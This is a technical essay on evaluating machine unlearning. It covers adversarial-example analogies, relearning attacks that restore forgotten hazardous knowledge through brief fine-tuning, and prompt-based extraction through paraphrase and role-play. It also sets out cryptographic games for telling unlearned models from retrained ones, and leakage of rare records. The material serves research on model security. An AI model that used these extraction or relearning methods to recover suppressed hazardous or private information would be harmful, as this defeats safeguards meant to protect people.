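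Carlini and colleagues accept that the small-change attacker is a limited model but defend it as a first test. A classifier that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, so resistance to tiny changes is necessary but not sufficient. Gilmer and colleagues had already pointed out in 2018 that the best solutions more or less optimised the test itself and had not generalised to other attackers. The two positions are compatible, since a classifier can pass the small-change test and still fail against other attackers.

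Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote both papers, adds a separate point about how to weigh ordinary and robust performance. It is usually too optimistic to assume that no attacker is present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. If an attacker is present with probability $p$, the relevant quantity is

$$(1-p)\,R_{\text{ordinary}}+p\,R_{\text{robust}}.$$

In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a robust classifier was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1 per cent of the time. Weighting average-case and worst-case results by how often attackers are present offers a similar compromise between the two standards for unlearning. This works if each disclosure does the same harm, but it gives too little weight to the worst case when one attacker can publish what they find, because a single success then exposes the information to everyone.

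### Small changes to forgotten pictures

The idea of a ball has a direct application to unlearning when the model is an image classifier. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, asked whether a classifier that seems to have forgotten a picture still recognises slightly altered copies of it. For a forgotten picture $x$ with label $y$, an unlearned classifier $m$ and a retrained classifier $a$, they define residual knowledge as

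$$r_\tau(x,y)=\frac{\Pr[m(x')=y]}{\Pr[a(x')=y]},$$

where $x'$ is a random copy of $x$ within distance $\tau$. If the unlearned classifier labels 90 of 100 altered copies correctly and the retrained one labels 60 correctly, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 suggests that the unlearned classifier still holds something about the picture. The score for a whole forget set is the average of these ratios.

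Hsu and colleagues also prove a theorem about formal guarantees of unlearning. A method satisfies $(\epsilon,\delta)$-unlearning if the probability of any set of outcomes is at most $e^\epsilon$ times its probability under retraining, plus $\delta$, and the same holds with the two exchanged. (These two symbols are unrelated to the size of a change in the formula for robust risk.) Suppose that every input is a point on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, and that the unlearned and retrained classifiers disagree on at least half of the sphere. Then, with probability at least

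$$\frac{2\delta}{1-e^{-\epsilon}}\left(1-O\!\left(e^{-2\epsilon-(d-1)\tau^2/2}\right)\right),$$

the two classifiers disagree on a given point or on another point within distance $\tau$ of it. The geometric reason is that in a space of many dimensions, a region that covers half of a sphere comes very close to almost every point on it.

The guaranteed probability of such disagreement can be tiny, although Hsu and colleagues call the disagreement inevitable. With $\epsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, which are ordinary values in privacy research, it is about 0.003 per cent regardless of the number of dimensions. The theorem also assumes a lot of disagreement at the start. Hsu and colleagues say that this condition is easy to meet when there are more than two labels, but almost every point on such a sphere looks like random noise, so disagreement there is little evidence of what happens near a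 photograph.

The experiments are better evidence. Hsu and colleagues made classifiers forget half of the pictures in one class in each of three photograph datasets. In CIFAR-10, more than 7 per cent of the forgotten pictures showed residual knowledge after changes of about 0.03, close to the usual limit of 8/255. The ratio also detected differences that standard tests had missed. On a small version of CIFAR-10, one method differed from the retrained classifier by an average of 3.2 percentage points across four measures of accuracy, nearly the best result, but its ratio stayed above 1.

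These figures need a baseline from comparing two separately retrained classifiers, which would show how much of the excess is chance. The retrained classifier recognises about 90 per cent of the forgotten CIFAR-10 pictures, because it has learned from other pictures of the same class. A second retrained classifier would make slightly different mistakes, so it would label some pictures correctly that the first gets wrong. Averaging ratios can also produce an excess when neither classifier is better overall. Suppose one retrained classifier recognises half of the altered copies of picture A and all those of picture B, and a second does the reverse. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, with an average of 1.25, although the two classifiers perform equally well overall. Hsu and colleagues leave retraining out of their charts because a classifier compared with itself scores exactly 1.

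Residual knowledge is mostly an average-case measure, despite its connection with adversarial examples, because it averages over altered copies of each picture and then over pictures. Hsu and colleagues also produced the copies with attacks of the kind that Mądry and colleagues used. On the small set, random noise gave ratios above 1 for most unlearning methods, but with the strongest attack the ratios of six methods stayed near 1. A stronger attacker should find at least as much as a weaker one, and Gilmer and colleagues treat the opposite pattern as a sign of an incomplete evaluation. A likely explanation is that the attack was run against the unlearned classifier alone, not used to search for copies on which the two classifiers differ.

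To reduce residual knowledge, Hsu and colleagues trained the classifier to get altered copies of forgotten pictures wrong, roughly the reverse of training for robustness. On CIFAR-10, the ratio stayed near 1 for changes below 0.01 and fell below 1 for larger ones. Accuracy on new pictures was 92.6 per cent, against 93.3 for the retrained classifier. They regard a ratio below 1 as more tolerable than a ratio above 1. In data-level unlearning, however, an observer could still detect this difference from retraining, as with language models that leak less than a retrained one.

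All these tests used ResNet and VGG image classifiers. Hsu and colleagues leave text generation as an open problem, partly because unlearning requests for language models often concern a whole concept rather than a particular training example.

### Small changes to the weights

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, applied the same mathematics to language models by letting the attacker change the weights instead of the input. They were responding to an easy attack. After a model had unlearned hazardous biology by negative preference optimization, one pass of training on as few as 20 samples from the forget set largely reversed the effect. Their training objective is

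$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\ \ell_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta).$$

The forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model has forgotten, and the retain loss $\ell_r$ is low when it performs well on everything else. The inner maximization searches for the small weight change, of size at most $\rho$, that most restores the forgotten knowledge. Training then searches for weights where no such change would restore it.

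Solving the inner problem exactly would be too expensive, so Fan and colleagues take one step of length $\rho$ in the direction in which the forget loss rises fastest. For small $\rho$, the result is approximately

$$\ell_f(\theta)+\rho\,\lVert\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\rVert,$$

which penalises a steep forget loss as well as a high one. If the loss is flat around the final weights, a little retraining should not change it much. On WMDP and MUSE, this training and related ways of flattening the loss consistently made models more resistant to relearning. It also helped against some adversarial prompts, although the objective contains no prompts.

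This is evidence that worst-case training can help a language model forget more durably, but it does not guarantee that the model will resist relearning. A single step may miss the most damaging change within the ball. Someone who has the weights can also retrain the model until it is far outside the ball, since the developer's limit $\rho$ applies only during the original training.

### Where the analogy fails for language models

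For pictures, the ball is convenient, but it also keeps the change small enough to leave the correct label as it was. If an attacker turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog and the classifier labels it "dog", the classifier has made no mistake. Rando and colleagues observe that this reason does not apply when the aim is to stop a language model from ever producing certain content. The output is unacceptable whatever the prompt, so the attacker has no original prompt to stay close to. Researchers therefore almost always allow any input.

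A set of paraphrases is perhaps the closest equivalent to the ball of small changes around an image, because a paraphrase keeps the meaning of a question just as a small change keeps the content of an image. But an attacker can also extract the same fact through role-play, a long conversation or a question about something else. Gilmer and colleagues would describe this attacker as having unconstrained input.

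Evaluators still have to exclude some inputs, such as a request to repeat text the attacker supplied. Rando and colleagues use this example to argue that there is no clear standard for which prompts count as valid attacks. Setting such a standard is harder for unlearning than for a safety rule against harmful text, because unlearning is a claim about what the model knows, and a prompt may supply part of the answer.

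Unlearning also has no counterpart to the correct label. A classifier that labels a cat as a toaster is clearly wrong. A right answer from an unlearned model is a failure of data-level unlearning only if it comes from the forgotten data and not from a guess, so the evaluator has to compare the model with one retrained without that data. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison for a model design in which the developer can switch off the component that holds a body of text, in this case the Harry Potter books. Optimised prompts extracted no more of the books from the unlearned model than from the retrained one, and the two models relearned the text at about the same speed.

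The third difference is whether the attacker can change the model. An attacker with full access to an image classifier may study its weights but not alter them, since otherwise they could retrain it to give wrong labels. In unlearning, many researchers let the attacker retrain the model, remove parts of it or interfere with its internal states, because the original aim was to protect against anyone who has the weights. Rando and colleagues call these threat models "overly strong". They add that such attacks are hard to evaluate, because the space of possible weights often has a thousand times as many dimensions as the space of inputs.

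Whether the threat model is too strong depends on how the developer releases the model and what it should forget. If the weights are public, any competent attacker can retrain the model, so a test that excludes retraining would miss a real risk. If customers can only send prompts, the results of a retraining test may not matter to them. Shankar and colleagues draw a similar distinction by type of material. They consider suppression enough to prevent word-for-word copying of protected text, because the person who tests for it usually only sends prompts, but they think hazardous knowledge must be truly removed.

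### Progress on the average and in the worst case

Without a bound on attacks, it is hard to tell whether a field is improving. Newer language models are often harder to attack than older ones. Some researchers see this as progress towards security, but Rando and colleagues argue that it is mostly progress in preventing average-case failures. They see hardly any improvement in the worst case, because most models still produce harmful text under attack. They add that rare successful attacks matter more as models become more capable.

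The earlier example of 1,000 ways to ask for an address illustrates the distinction. If unlearning reduces the number of phrasings that work from 500 to one, average leakage falls from 50 per cent to 0.1 per cent, while worst-case leakage stays at 100 per cent. But an attacker who can try only 100 different phrasings, chosen at random, goes from almost certain success to a 10 per cent chance. Reducing average leakage can therefore also protect against a strong attacker, provided that the attacker has a limited number of attempts and cannot tell in advance which phrasing works.

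Rando and colleagues propose more work on bounded problems of this sort, where researchers can define success exactly and compare methods. They still consider realistic attacks valuable when the potential harm is clear. They ask researchers to say whether a paper aims to expose a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding, and to use well-defined problems for the second aim.

Rando and colleagues consider several objections. One is that the older problems were toys and the field has at last moved on to real security. They agree that the old attacker was artificial, but argue that without a precise problem it is difficult to tell a better defence from a weaker test. Another is that language models make the task easier, because a classifier must sometimes say "guacamole" and sometimes "cat", whereas a language model must never explain how to build a bomb. They answer that a model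 can reveal the same knowledge in many forms, including through answers to a series of harmless-looking questions. A third objection is that several imperfect layers of protection may together reduce the risk enough. They accept that this protects users, but warn that complicated and secret systems are difficult for outsiders to test.

For language models, a bounded problem might limit the attacker to a prefix of fixed length or to small edits of a sentence. *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (2026), a survey, gives a more general version. In simplified form, the attacker solves

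$$\max_p\ S(p;c)-\lambda\,\Delta(p,p_0)\quad\text{with at most }Q_{\max}\text{ queries and a harmless-looking }p,$$

where $S$ measures how much of the forgotten concept $c$ the prompt $p$ brings back, and $\Delta$ measures how far $p$ is from a starting prompt $p_0$. The penalty on distance does some of the work of the ball, and the cap on queries adds an attack budget.

The history of image classifiers is a reason for caution about this proposal. Researchers worked for years on a precise, bounded problem, and the defences they built gave little protection from other attacks. Rando and colleagues themselves note that even this narrow problem remains largely unsolved. A bounded test of unlearning would probably also encourage methods tailored to the test.

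A test with a restricted attacker would still be useful for refuting claims of unlearning. If a model leaks more to that attacker than a retrained model would, it also fails against any attacker who can do everything the restricted one can and more. A model that passes has met the standard only for attackers who stay within the limits.

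## A cryptographic game: can an attacker tell the unlearned model from a retrained one?

Each test described so far covers one kind of attacker, and a model that passes it may still fail against another. Cryptographers long had the same problem, because a cipher could resist every known attack until somebody thought of a new one. They now call a cipher secure only if no attacker with realistic computing power can win a precisely defined game against it. Researchers have defined similar games for unlearning.

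### How a security game works

In a security game, a challenger runs the system under test, and an attacker tries to learn something the system should hide. In the standard game for encryption, the attacker writes two messages of equal length and gives them to the challenger. The challenger secretly flips a coin, encrypts the first message if it lands heads and the second if it lands tails, and returns the encrypted message. The attacker then guesses which message was encrypted. Cryptographers call the result of the coin flip the hidden bit.

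Consider a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. An attacker who submits "AAAA" and "ABCD" wins every time, because only the first message turns into four identical letters. Someone who guesses blindly wins half the time. The attacker's advantage measures the difference:

$$\text{Adv}=\big|\,2\Pr[\text{right guess}]-1\,\big|.$$

An attacker's advantage is 0 if they guess blindly, 0.2 if they are right 60 per cent of the time, and 1 if they are always right.

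The attacker knows both messages because if the encrypted text doesn't help someone who has narrowed the possibilities down to two, it won't help anyone who knows less. The attacker also chooses the messages, because the designer cannot know in advance which ones people will need to keep secret.

In most versions, the attacker can ask for encryptions of any messages it chooses. This rules out any cipher that always encrypts a message in the same way, because the attacker can ask for the encryption of the first message and compare it with the ciphertext it was given. A secure cipher therefore needs fresh randomness for each encryption. The same argument applies to unlearning, as discussed below.

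An attacker with unlimited time could try every key, so the definition covers only efficient attackers. Their running time may grow no faster than some power of the security parameter $\lambda$, which is typically the length of the key in bits. Even an efficient attacker may guess the key by luck, so the definition permits a negligible advantage. A function $f$ is negligible if

$$\lim_{\lambda\to\infty} f(\lambda)\,\lambda^{c}=0\quad\text{for every } c>0.$$

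For example, $2^{-\lambda}$ is negligible and $1/\lambda^{10}$ is not. With a 128-bit key, $2^{-\lambda}$ is about $3\times10^{-39}$.

Nobody can test every efficient attacker, so failed attacks can't establish an upper bound on how well such attackers could do. Cryptographers establish one by proving that any efficient attacker who could win the game could also quickly solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be hard. The bound holds if that belief is right.

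### Differential privacy and certified removal

Another family of guarantees holds whatever the attacker's computing power. Differential privacy is a property of a randomised procedure $M$, for example a training program that turns a dataset into a model. The procedure is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of outcomes,

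$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\epsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0, and that training without your medical file has a 10 per cent chance of producing a model that reveals your diagnosis. Including the file can raise that chance to about 11 per cent at most. This is a worst-case guarantee because it holds for every dataset, record and outcome. Developers usually obtain it by adding random noise, which tends to make the model less accurate.

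Certified removal applies the same inequality to unlearning. If $A$ is the training program and $U$ the unlearning method, it requires

$$\Pr[U(A(D),D_f)\in S]\le e^{\epsilon}\Pr[A(D_r)\in S]+\delta,$$

and the same with the two probabilities exchanged. This is the guarantee in the theorem by Hsu and colleagues about classifiers on a sphere. A differentially private training program satisfies it for any single record without any unlearning, because the record hardly affected the model in the first place.

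Suppose an attacker receives one model, which is equally likely to be unlearned or retrained, and knows nothing about the original. Certified removal limits the attacker's success to

$$\Pr[\text{right guess}]\le\frac{e^{\epsilon}+\delta}{e^{\epsilon}+1}.$$

When $\delta$ is close to 0, the attacker can win at most about 52.5 per cent of games if $\epsilon$ is 0.1, and about 73 per cent if $\epsilon$ is 1. Privacy researchers regard an $\epsilon$ of 1 as ordinary, but cryptographers would reject a cipher that let attackers win 73 per cent of games.

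### Computational unlearning

Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, adapt the encryption game to unlearning. It goes as follows:

1. The attacker chooses the whole training set and gives it to the challenger.
2. The challenger trains the original model and gives it to the attacker, along with the training and unlearning programs.
3. The attacker chooses the forget set.
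4. The challenger applies the unlearning method to the original model, and separately trains a new model on the remaining data.
5. The challenger flips a coin to decide the order of these two models and presents them to the attacker.
6. The attacker says which of them is the unlearned one.

In the white-box version, the attacker receives the weights of both models in step 5. In the black-box version, the attacker can only send them inputs and read the outputs, but still has the original model in full. A method achieves computational unlearning if every efficient attacker guesses correctly with probability below $\tfrac12+\text{negl}(\lambda)$, where $\text{negl}(\lambda)$ is a negligible function.

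This game is close to a pure worst case, because the attacker chooses the data, the records to forget and the questions. Brimhall and colleagues admit that few real attackers would know so much, but a method that defeats this attacker also defeats every weaker one. They add that a real attacker could have some control over the forget set, because the right to erasure lets users choose what a developer must delete.

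A nearest-neighbour classifier passes easily. It stores all its training examples and labels a new item by looking up the most similar ones. Deleting an example leaves exactly the model that would have existed without it, so the attacker has nothing to detect. Retraining a neural network from scratch with fresh randomness would also pass, because both models would then come from the same distribution. The definition can therefore be met, but it is hard to meet with less computation than retraining, especially for a method that has access only to the original model and the forget set, as in the formal definition.

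The meaning of $\lambda$ is less clear here. A cipher's designer can make the attacker's advantage as small as desired by lengthening the key. A neural network has no obvious equivalent to key length, and Brimhall and colleagues leave $\lambda$ as an abstract input to the program that sets the initial weights.

### Rerunning the unlearning method

Brimhall and colleagues prove that no deterministic unlearning method can pass when training is random, as it is for neural networks. The attacker has the original model, the forget set and the unlearning program. Because a deterministic program always gives the same result from the same inputs, the attacker can run it and get exactly the model that the challenger got. The attacker then names whichever of the two models in step 5 matches this copy.

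The attack fails only if the retrained model happens to be identical, in which case the attacker has to guess. If $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the most likely retrained model, the attacker wins with probability at least

$$1-\frac{p_{\max}}{2}.$$

Two training runs of a neural network almost never end with identical weights, so the attacker almost always wins. The same argument is made against ciphers without randomness, with messages in place of models. In the black-box version, the attacker compares outputs instead of weights and needs an input on which the two models differ.

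A companion theorem covers deterministic training, where the attacker can compute the retrained model. The unlearning method therefore passes only if it reproduces that model exactly.

The theorem about random training doesn't show that deterministic methods leave information behind, because a method can fail the game simply by being predictable. Suppose a developer retrains from scratch on the retain set, but with a published random seed that fixes every chance event in training. The new model was never trained on the forgotten data and contains nothing from it. Yet the method fails, because an attacker who knows the seed can repeat the run and identify the model. The developer only has to draw a secret seed to fix this.

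Randomness is also not enough. If a method adds a little noise to the final weights, the attacker can pick the model closer to their own copy. The noise would have to hide the difference between the usual results of the method and of retraining.

The theorem also explains how a method can satisfy certified removal and still lose the game. The probabilities in certified removal are taken partly over the randomness in training the original model. An attacker who has the original model knows the outcome of that randomness, so it no longer makes the unlearned model harder to identify. Brimhall and colleagues suggest that certified removal with a tight enough bound may suffice when the attacker does not have the original.

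### Why noisy answers lead to a useless model

Differential privacy offers one way to pass the black-box version. The developer leaves the original model as it is and adds fresh random noise to every answer. Brimhall and colleagues show that this passes only if the noise is strong enough to satisfy

$$\epsilon\le\ln\big(1+\text{negl}(\lambda)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\delta\le\text{negl}(\lambda).$$

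With weaker noise, each answer reveals a little about the data, and an attacker who asks enough questions can add these small amounts together.

Under these conditions, no single record has a noticeable effect on the answers. But the attacker may put the entire training set into the forget set. The retrained model is then trained on no data, and the unlearned model, which is the original, must be indistinguishable from it. The original is therefore no more useful than a network with random weights.

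In their abstract, Brimhall and colleagues describe the result as a collapse of utility for approaches based on differential privacy, but they proved it only for noise added to the answers and say it does not necessarily apply to noise added during training. Utility collapses because the developer changes nothing after the request. A method that removed the forget set could give useful answers before the request, even if its answers became useless once the attacker had asked it to forget everything.

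### What two simple tests detected

Brimhall and colleagues tested four unlearning methods using ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Bad teacher unlearning trains the model to imitate an untrained network on the forgotten pictures. Amnesiac unlearning reverses the training steps that used those pictures. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) shrinks the weights that matter most for them. Certified deep unlearning comes with a certified-removal guarantee.

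The researchers used two tests to identify the models, without rerunning the unlearning methods. One used a membership inference attack, which guesses from a model's outputs whether an item was in its training data. Developers often try to make this attack's score as low as possible, and many of the unlearned models scored lower than the retrained ones. An attacker can recognize an unlearned model by a score that is too low, as with language models that leak less than a retrained one.

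The other test measured how far each candidate $M$ had moved from the original model $M_o$ on slightly noisy copies $x'$ of the forgotten pictures:

$$\sum_{x\in D_f} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x')\,\|\,M_o(x')\big),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is 0 when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. Unlearned models usually stayed much closer to the original than retrained models did.

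For each method and size of forget set, the researchers ran 128 trials with randomly chosen pictures. The attacker guessed right more than 60 per cent of the time at every size, and more often as the forget set grew. With 128 trials, a rate of 60 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the results. When the forget set was a whole class of 5,000 pictures, both tests were right every time.

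The divergence test also identified certified deep unlearning in every trial, at five noise settings from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-1}$. The unlearned model's score rose with the noise and passed the retrained model's score at a setting between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-2}$, so a developer who chose a setting near that point would make the test much less effective. Brimhall and colleagues also list the method as deterministic, which is hard to reconcile with its having a noise setting.

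They expect the definition to extend to language models but tested only image classifiers. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) sets out a game with a weaker attacker, who sees only one model's output for one record and must say whether that model is unlearned or retrained. The game is meant to measure how close a method comes to retraining, not to imitate a real attack.

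For language models, TOFU's forget quality score is in effect an attack of this kind, limited to a single statistical test. Passing it doesn't show that a model would withstand other attacks. Cho and colleagues found another one, based on the unusually low probabilities that unlearned models assign to retrained models' answers.

### A game that averages over the data

Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, had earlier proposed a game with a different secret. The challenger randomly divides a dataset into a retain set, a forget set and a test set, with the forget and test sets equal in size. The original model is trained on the retain and forget sets, then unlearns the forget set. The attacker gets the unlearned model and some records, all from either the forget set or the test set, and has to say which set they came from.

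For an attacker $\mathcal A$ and an unlearning method $U$, the advantage is

$$\text{Adv}(\mathcal A,U)=\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\Pr(\mathcal A\text{ says “forgotten”}\mid\text{forget set})-\Pr(\mathcal A\text{ says “forgotten”}\mid\text{test set})\big]\Big|,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_s$ is the average over all possible divisions of the data. The quality of the unlearning method is 1 minus the greatest advantage of any efficient attacker. The measure therefore takes the worst case over attackers and the average over records.

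Retraining always scores a perfect 1 because every division of the data has a mirror image in which the forget set and the test set are swapped. Suppose an attacker calls every cat picture "forgotten". If the forget set has more cats in one division, the test set has more in the mirror image. The retrained model saw neither set and comes from the same distribution both times, so the attacker's bias cancels out. With a single division, the bias would remain and retraining could appear to leak. Tu and colleagues show that one division and its mirror image are enough to guarantee retraining a perfect score, which makes the measure practical.

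They also derive a limit on the advantage from certified removal:

$$\text{Adv}\le 2\left(1-\frac{2-2\delta}{e^{\epsilon}+1}\right).$$

This limit is weak unless $\epsilon$ is very small. It allows an advantage of up to 0.92 when $\epsilon$ is 1, and any advantage when $\epsilon$ is above about 1.1. The experiments meant to confirm the limit used values of 50, 150 and 600. Quality did fall as $\epsilon$ rose, but the limit doesn't restrict the advantage at those values.

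On CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, retraining scored 0.993. SSD scored 0.888, the best result among methods that need less compute than retraining. The original model scored 0.587 with no unlearning, although it should have scored very low. Tu and colleagues attribute this partly to weak attackers, which could use only four known attacks that judge one record at a time. The scores are therefore upper limits on unlearning quality, as with any search for the worst case.

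SSD also shows how much the result of a game depends on what the attacker knows. SSD can never pass the game of Brimhall and colleagues, because it is deterministic and the attacker has the original model. In the game of Tu and colleagues, the attacker doesn't have the original model and has to work out whether a record was in the forget set. Whether a record was in the forget set is closer to what a person who requests erasure wants to hide.

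### Who chooses what the model must forget

Tu and colleagues choose the forget set at random because it is hard to estimate which records people will ask a developer to remove, and because their proofs require random selection. They accept that some forget sets, such as a whole class of pictures, are much harder to unlearn. If people with unusual records are more exposed than others, testing on random forget sets will underestimate the risk to them.

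Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging Forgets*, searched for the hardest forget set instead. Their search adjusts the choice of pictures so that the unlearned model still classifies them well:

$$\min_{D_f}\ \sum_{z\in D_f}\ell\big(\theta_u(D_f);z\big),$$

where $\theta_u(D_f)$ is the model after unlearning $D_f$, and $\ell$ is its loss on the picture $z$. They then applied nine unlearning methods to CIFAR-10 and compared the results with retraining. The table gives the average gap from retraining for six of them, in percentage points, over four measures of accuracy and membership inference. The forget set was 10 per cent of the data.

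| Method | Gives forgotten pictures false labels | Random forget set | "Worst-case" forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | No | 2.00 | 1.37 |
| Fine-tuning of the last layers only | No | 4.36 | 0.08 |
| SCRUB | No | 9.91 | 0.82 |
| Random labels | Yes | 4.38 | 24.88 |
| Boundary shrinking | Yes | 6.84 | 37.22 |
| SalUn | Yes | 1.89 | 24.51 |

SalUn is closest to retraining on random forget sets but more than 24 points away on the supposedly worst-case sets selected by search, so testing on random sets can greatly overstate how well a method works. But methods that don't use false labels did better on the selected sets than on random ones. The search had found typical pictures, which a classifier can recognise from similar ones that remain in the training data. The retrained model misclassified about 5 per cent of the forgotten pictures in random sets but none in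 the selected sets. A method that barely changes the original model therefore matches retraining almost perfectly on the selected sets.

An attacker in a security game would look for the forget set on which the unlearned and retrained models differ most, whereas Fan and colleagues looked for the one on which the unlearned model still does well. They found large gaps for methods that use false labels, so the worst case for those methods is at least that bad. The small gaps they found for the other methods don't show that those methods are safe.

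Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, studied rare records in language models. One of their datasets consists of emails from the energy company Enron, in which the Houston area code 713 appears 135,307 times and the Allentown code 484 appears once. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama-2 7B on emails from this dataset, then unlearned 1 per cent of them from each model. The unlearned emails were either a random sample, the same sample with each area code changed to the rarest one, or real emails with the rarest codes. Comparing the first two sets isolates the effect of rarity, because they differ only in their area codes.

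To measure leakage, they used the AUC of a membership inference attack, which is the probability that the attack ranks a forgotten email above an unseen one. Their score compares the unlearned model with a retrained one:

$$\text{PL}=\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

A score of 0 means this attack finds no difference between the unlearned model and a retrained one. The table gives some results for GPT-2, using an attack based on the model's loss.

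| Method | Random emails | Same emails, rarest area code | Real emails, rarest area codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| Retraining the last layers only | 0.027 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.089 | 0.140 | 0.127 |
| SCRUB | 0.167 | 0.251 | 0.321 |

In most combinations of method, attack, dataset and model, leakage was at least 20 per cent higher for the rare records. Much of this difference existed before unlearning, because the model had memorised the rare emails more strongly. Whether the rare emails are also harder to unlearn depends on the method. Retraining the last layers removed 86 per cent of the leakage for random emails and 64 per cent for real rare ones, but gradient ascent removed 53 per cent for the random emails and 63 per cent for the rare ones. There were also exceptions on Llama-2, where gradient ascent pushed the score for random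 emails further below zero than the scores for rare ones.

Wei and colleagues propose reporting the result for the worst of the three forget sets. This is far from a maximum over every possible forget set, but it requires only a few extra runs.

*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) considers it more realistic to assume that the attacker neither knows nor controls the forget set. In its game, the attacker sees how the original and unlearned models respond to a randomly selected record and must infer whether it was in each model's training data. This assumption is more realistic for many attackers, but the owner of a rare record is more exposed whether or not an attacker chose that record, so the results for rare emails matter even with a less powerful attacker.

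### Detecting unlearning and extracting the fact

If a method achieves computational unlearning, no efficient attack can extract noticeably more from the unlearned model than from a retrained one. Suppose some attack extracts a fact from the unlearned model with probability $p_u$ and from the retrained one with probability $p_r$. A player in the game can run the attack on the first of the two models and call it the unlearned one if the attack succeeds, and the retrained one if it fails. The player is then right with probability

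$$\tfrac12\,p_u+\tfrac12\,(1-p_r)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,(p_u-p_r).$$

The player chose the training data and knows the right answer, so they can check whether the attack succeeded. If every efficient player's advantage is negligible, $p_u$ therefore cannot exceed $p_r$ by more than a negligible amount. Passing the game settles the data-level question for every efficient extraction attack, including those not yet invented.

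Failing the game proves much less than passing it. If $p_u$ is 30 per cent and $p_r$ is 10 per cent, the attacker wins 60 per cent of the time, but an attacker could also reach that rate for reasons unrelated to the forgotten data. Suppose a developer retrains a model without the forget set and adds one harmless quirk, so that it answers "purple" to a certain string of nonsense. An attacker who knows about the quirk wins every time without learning anything about the forgotten data.

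Losing a security game is usually more serious for a cipher than for an unlearning method, because the cipher's hidden bit concerns the contents of a secret message. Here the hidden bit is which of two models went through unlearning, and a company may announce that. The attacker also has the original model, and extracting the fact from it would be easier. I think the success rates Brimhall and colleagues report are good evidence that the methods do not reproduce retraining, but poor evidence of how much an outsider could extract.

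Detection can still do harm when it reveals the subject of a removal request. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes an attacker who wants to find out which prompts a model was made to forget. The attacker has neither the original model nor the training data, and can only send the unlearned model a limited number of text queries. A successful attacker would learn which questions about a person the developer had suppressed, but not the answers.

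Brimhall and colleagues suggest weaker versions of their definition, for example ones that deny the attacker access to the original model or allow the attacker a limited but non-negligible advantage. An evaluator could then report that the best known attack had an advantage of 0.05, which is more informative than saying that a method had failed.

### Facts that a retrained model can infer

Even passing this test perfectly does not limit how much an unlearned model can leak. In the TOFU experiments by Reisizadeh and colleagues, the retrained model gave a supposedly forgotten answer to 62 per cent of questions within 128 tries, and an unlearned model indistinguishable from it would do the same. Brimhall and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may infer some concepts without any explicit training data.

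Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, conclude that indistinguishability is the wrong goal. They prefer a model that trained on someone's data and reliably keeps it private to one that never saw the data but may still reveal it. In one experiment, retraining a classifier without some ImageNet pictures reduced its accuracy on those pictures from 84 to 33 per cent. But when the classifier could give a list of plausible labels instead of a single one, the list included the right label almost as often as before retraining. As with GPT-J's lists of candidate answers, testing only the first answer can underestimate how much a model can still work out.

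They also argue that closeness to a retrained model guarantees nothing about behaviour. They changed the weights of five image classifiers by at most 2 per cent and reduced accuracy by 12 to 82 percentage points. This is a good objection to measuring the distance between two sets of weights, but certified removal compares the probabilities that unlearning and retraining produce a model in a given set. Its inequality covers every such set, including all models that reveal a certain address. If retraining produces such a model 1 per cent of the time, a method certified with an $\epsilon$ of 1 and a negligible $\delta$ does so at most 2.7 per cent of the time.

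The objection that a retrained model may itself leak is harder to answer, because it concerns the goal. Alkhatib and colleagues propose to control the outputs directly. In the simplest version, the developer guarantees that

$$\Pr_{\text{retain}}[\text{right answer}]\ge 1-\alpha\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Pr_{\text{forget}}[\text{wrong answer}]\ge\beta,$$

and demonstrates this on a sample of questions. No retrained model is necessary, and a developer could replace right and wrong answers with another measure, such as whether the output contains private information. This suits knowledge-level unlearning. It does not establish that the data left the model, and Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge that data-protection law may require exactly that. They would pursue that requirement separately.

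The guarantee from Alkhatib and colleagues is also an average over questions drawn from the same distribution as the sample. They acknowledge that it can fail when an attacker probes the forgotten material, and they suggest statistical methods that allow for a change in the distribution. Those methods require some information about how the questions will change, or a limit on how much they will change, and neither is available when an attacker searches for the most revealing question.

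## Models that never saw the data: can any model meet a worst-case standard?

Even a retrained model gave supposedly forgotten answers to most TOFU questions when Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled it 128 times. Critics of worst-case standards can turn this into a general argument:

1. A worst-case standard counts a fact as forgotten only if no attacker can get it out of the model.
2. An attacker with enough freedom can put the fact into the model, by typing it into the prompt or by training the model on it, and then get it out again.
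3. This works on any capable model, including one that never held the fact.
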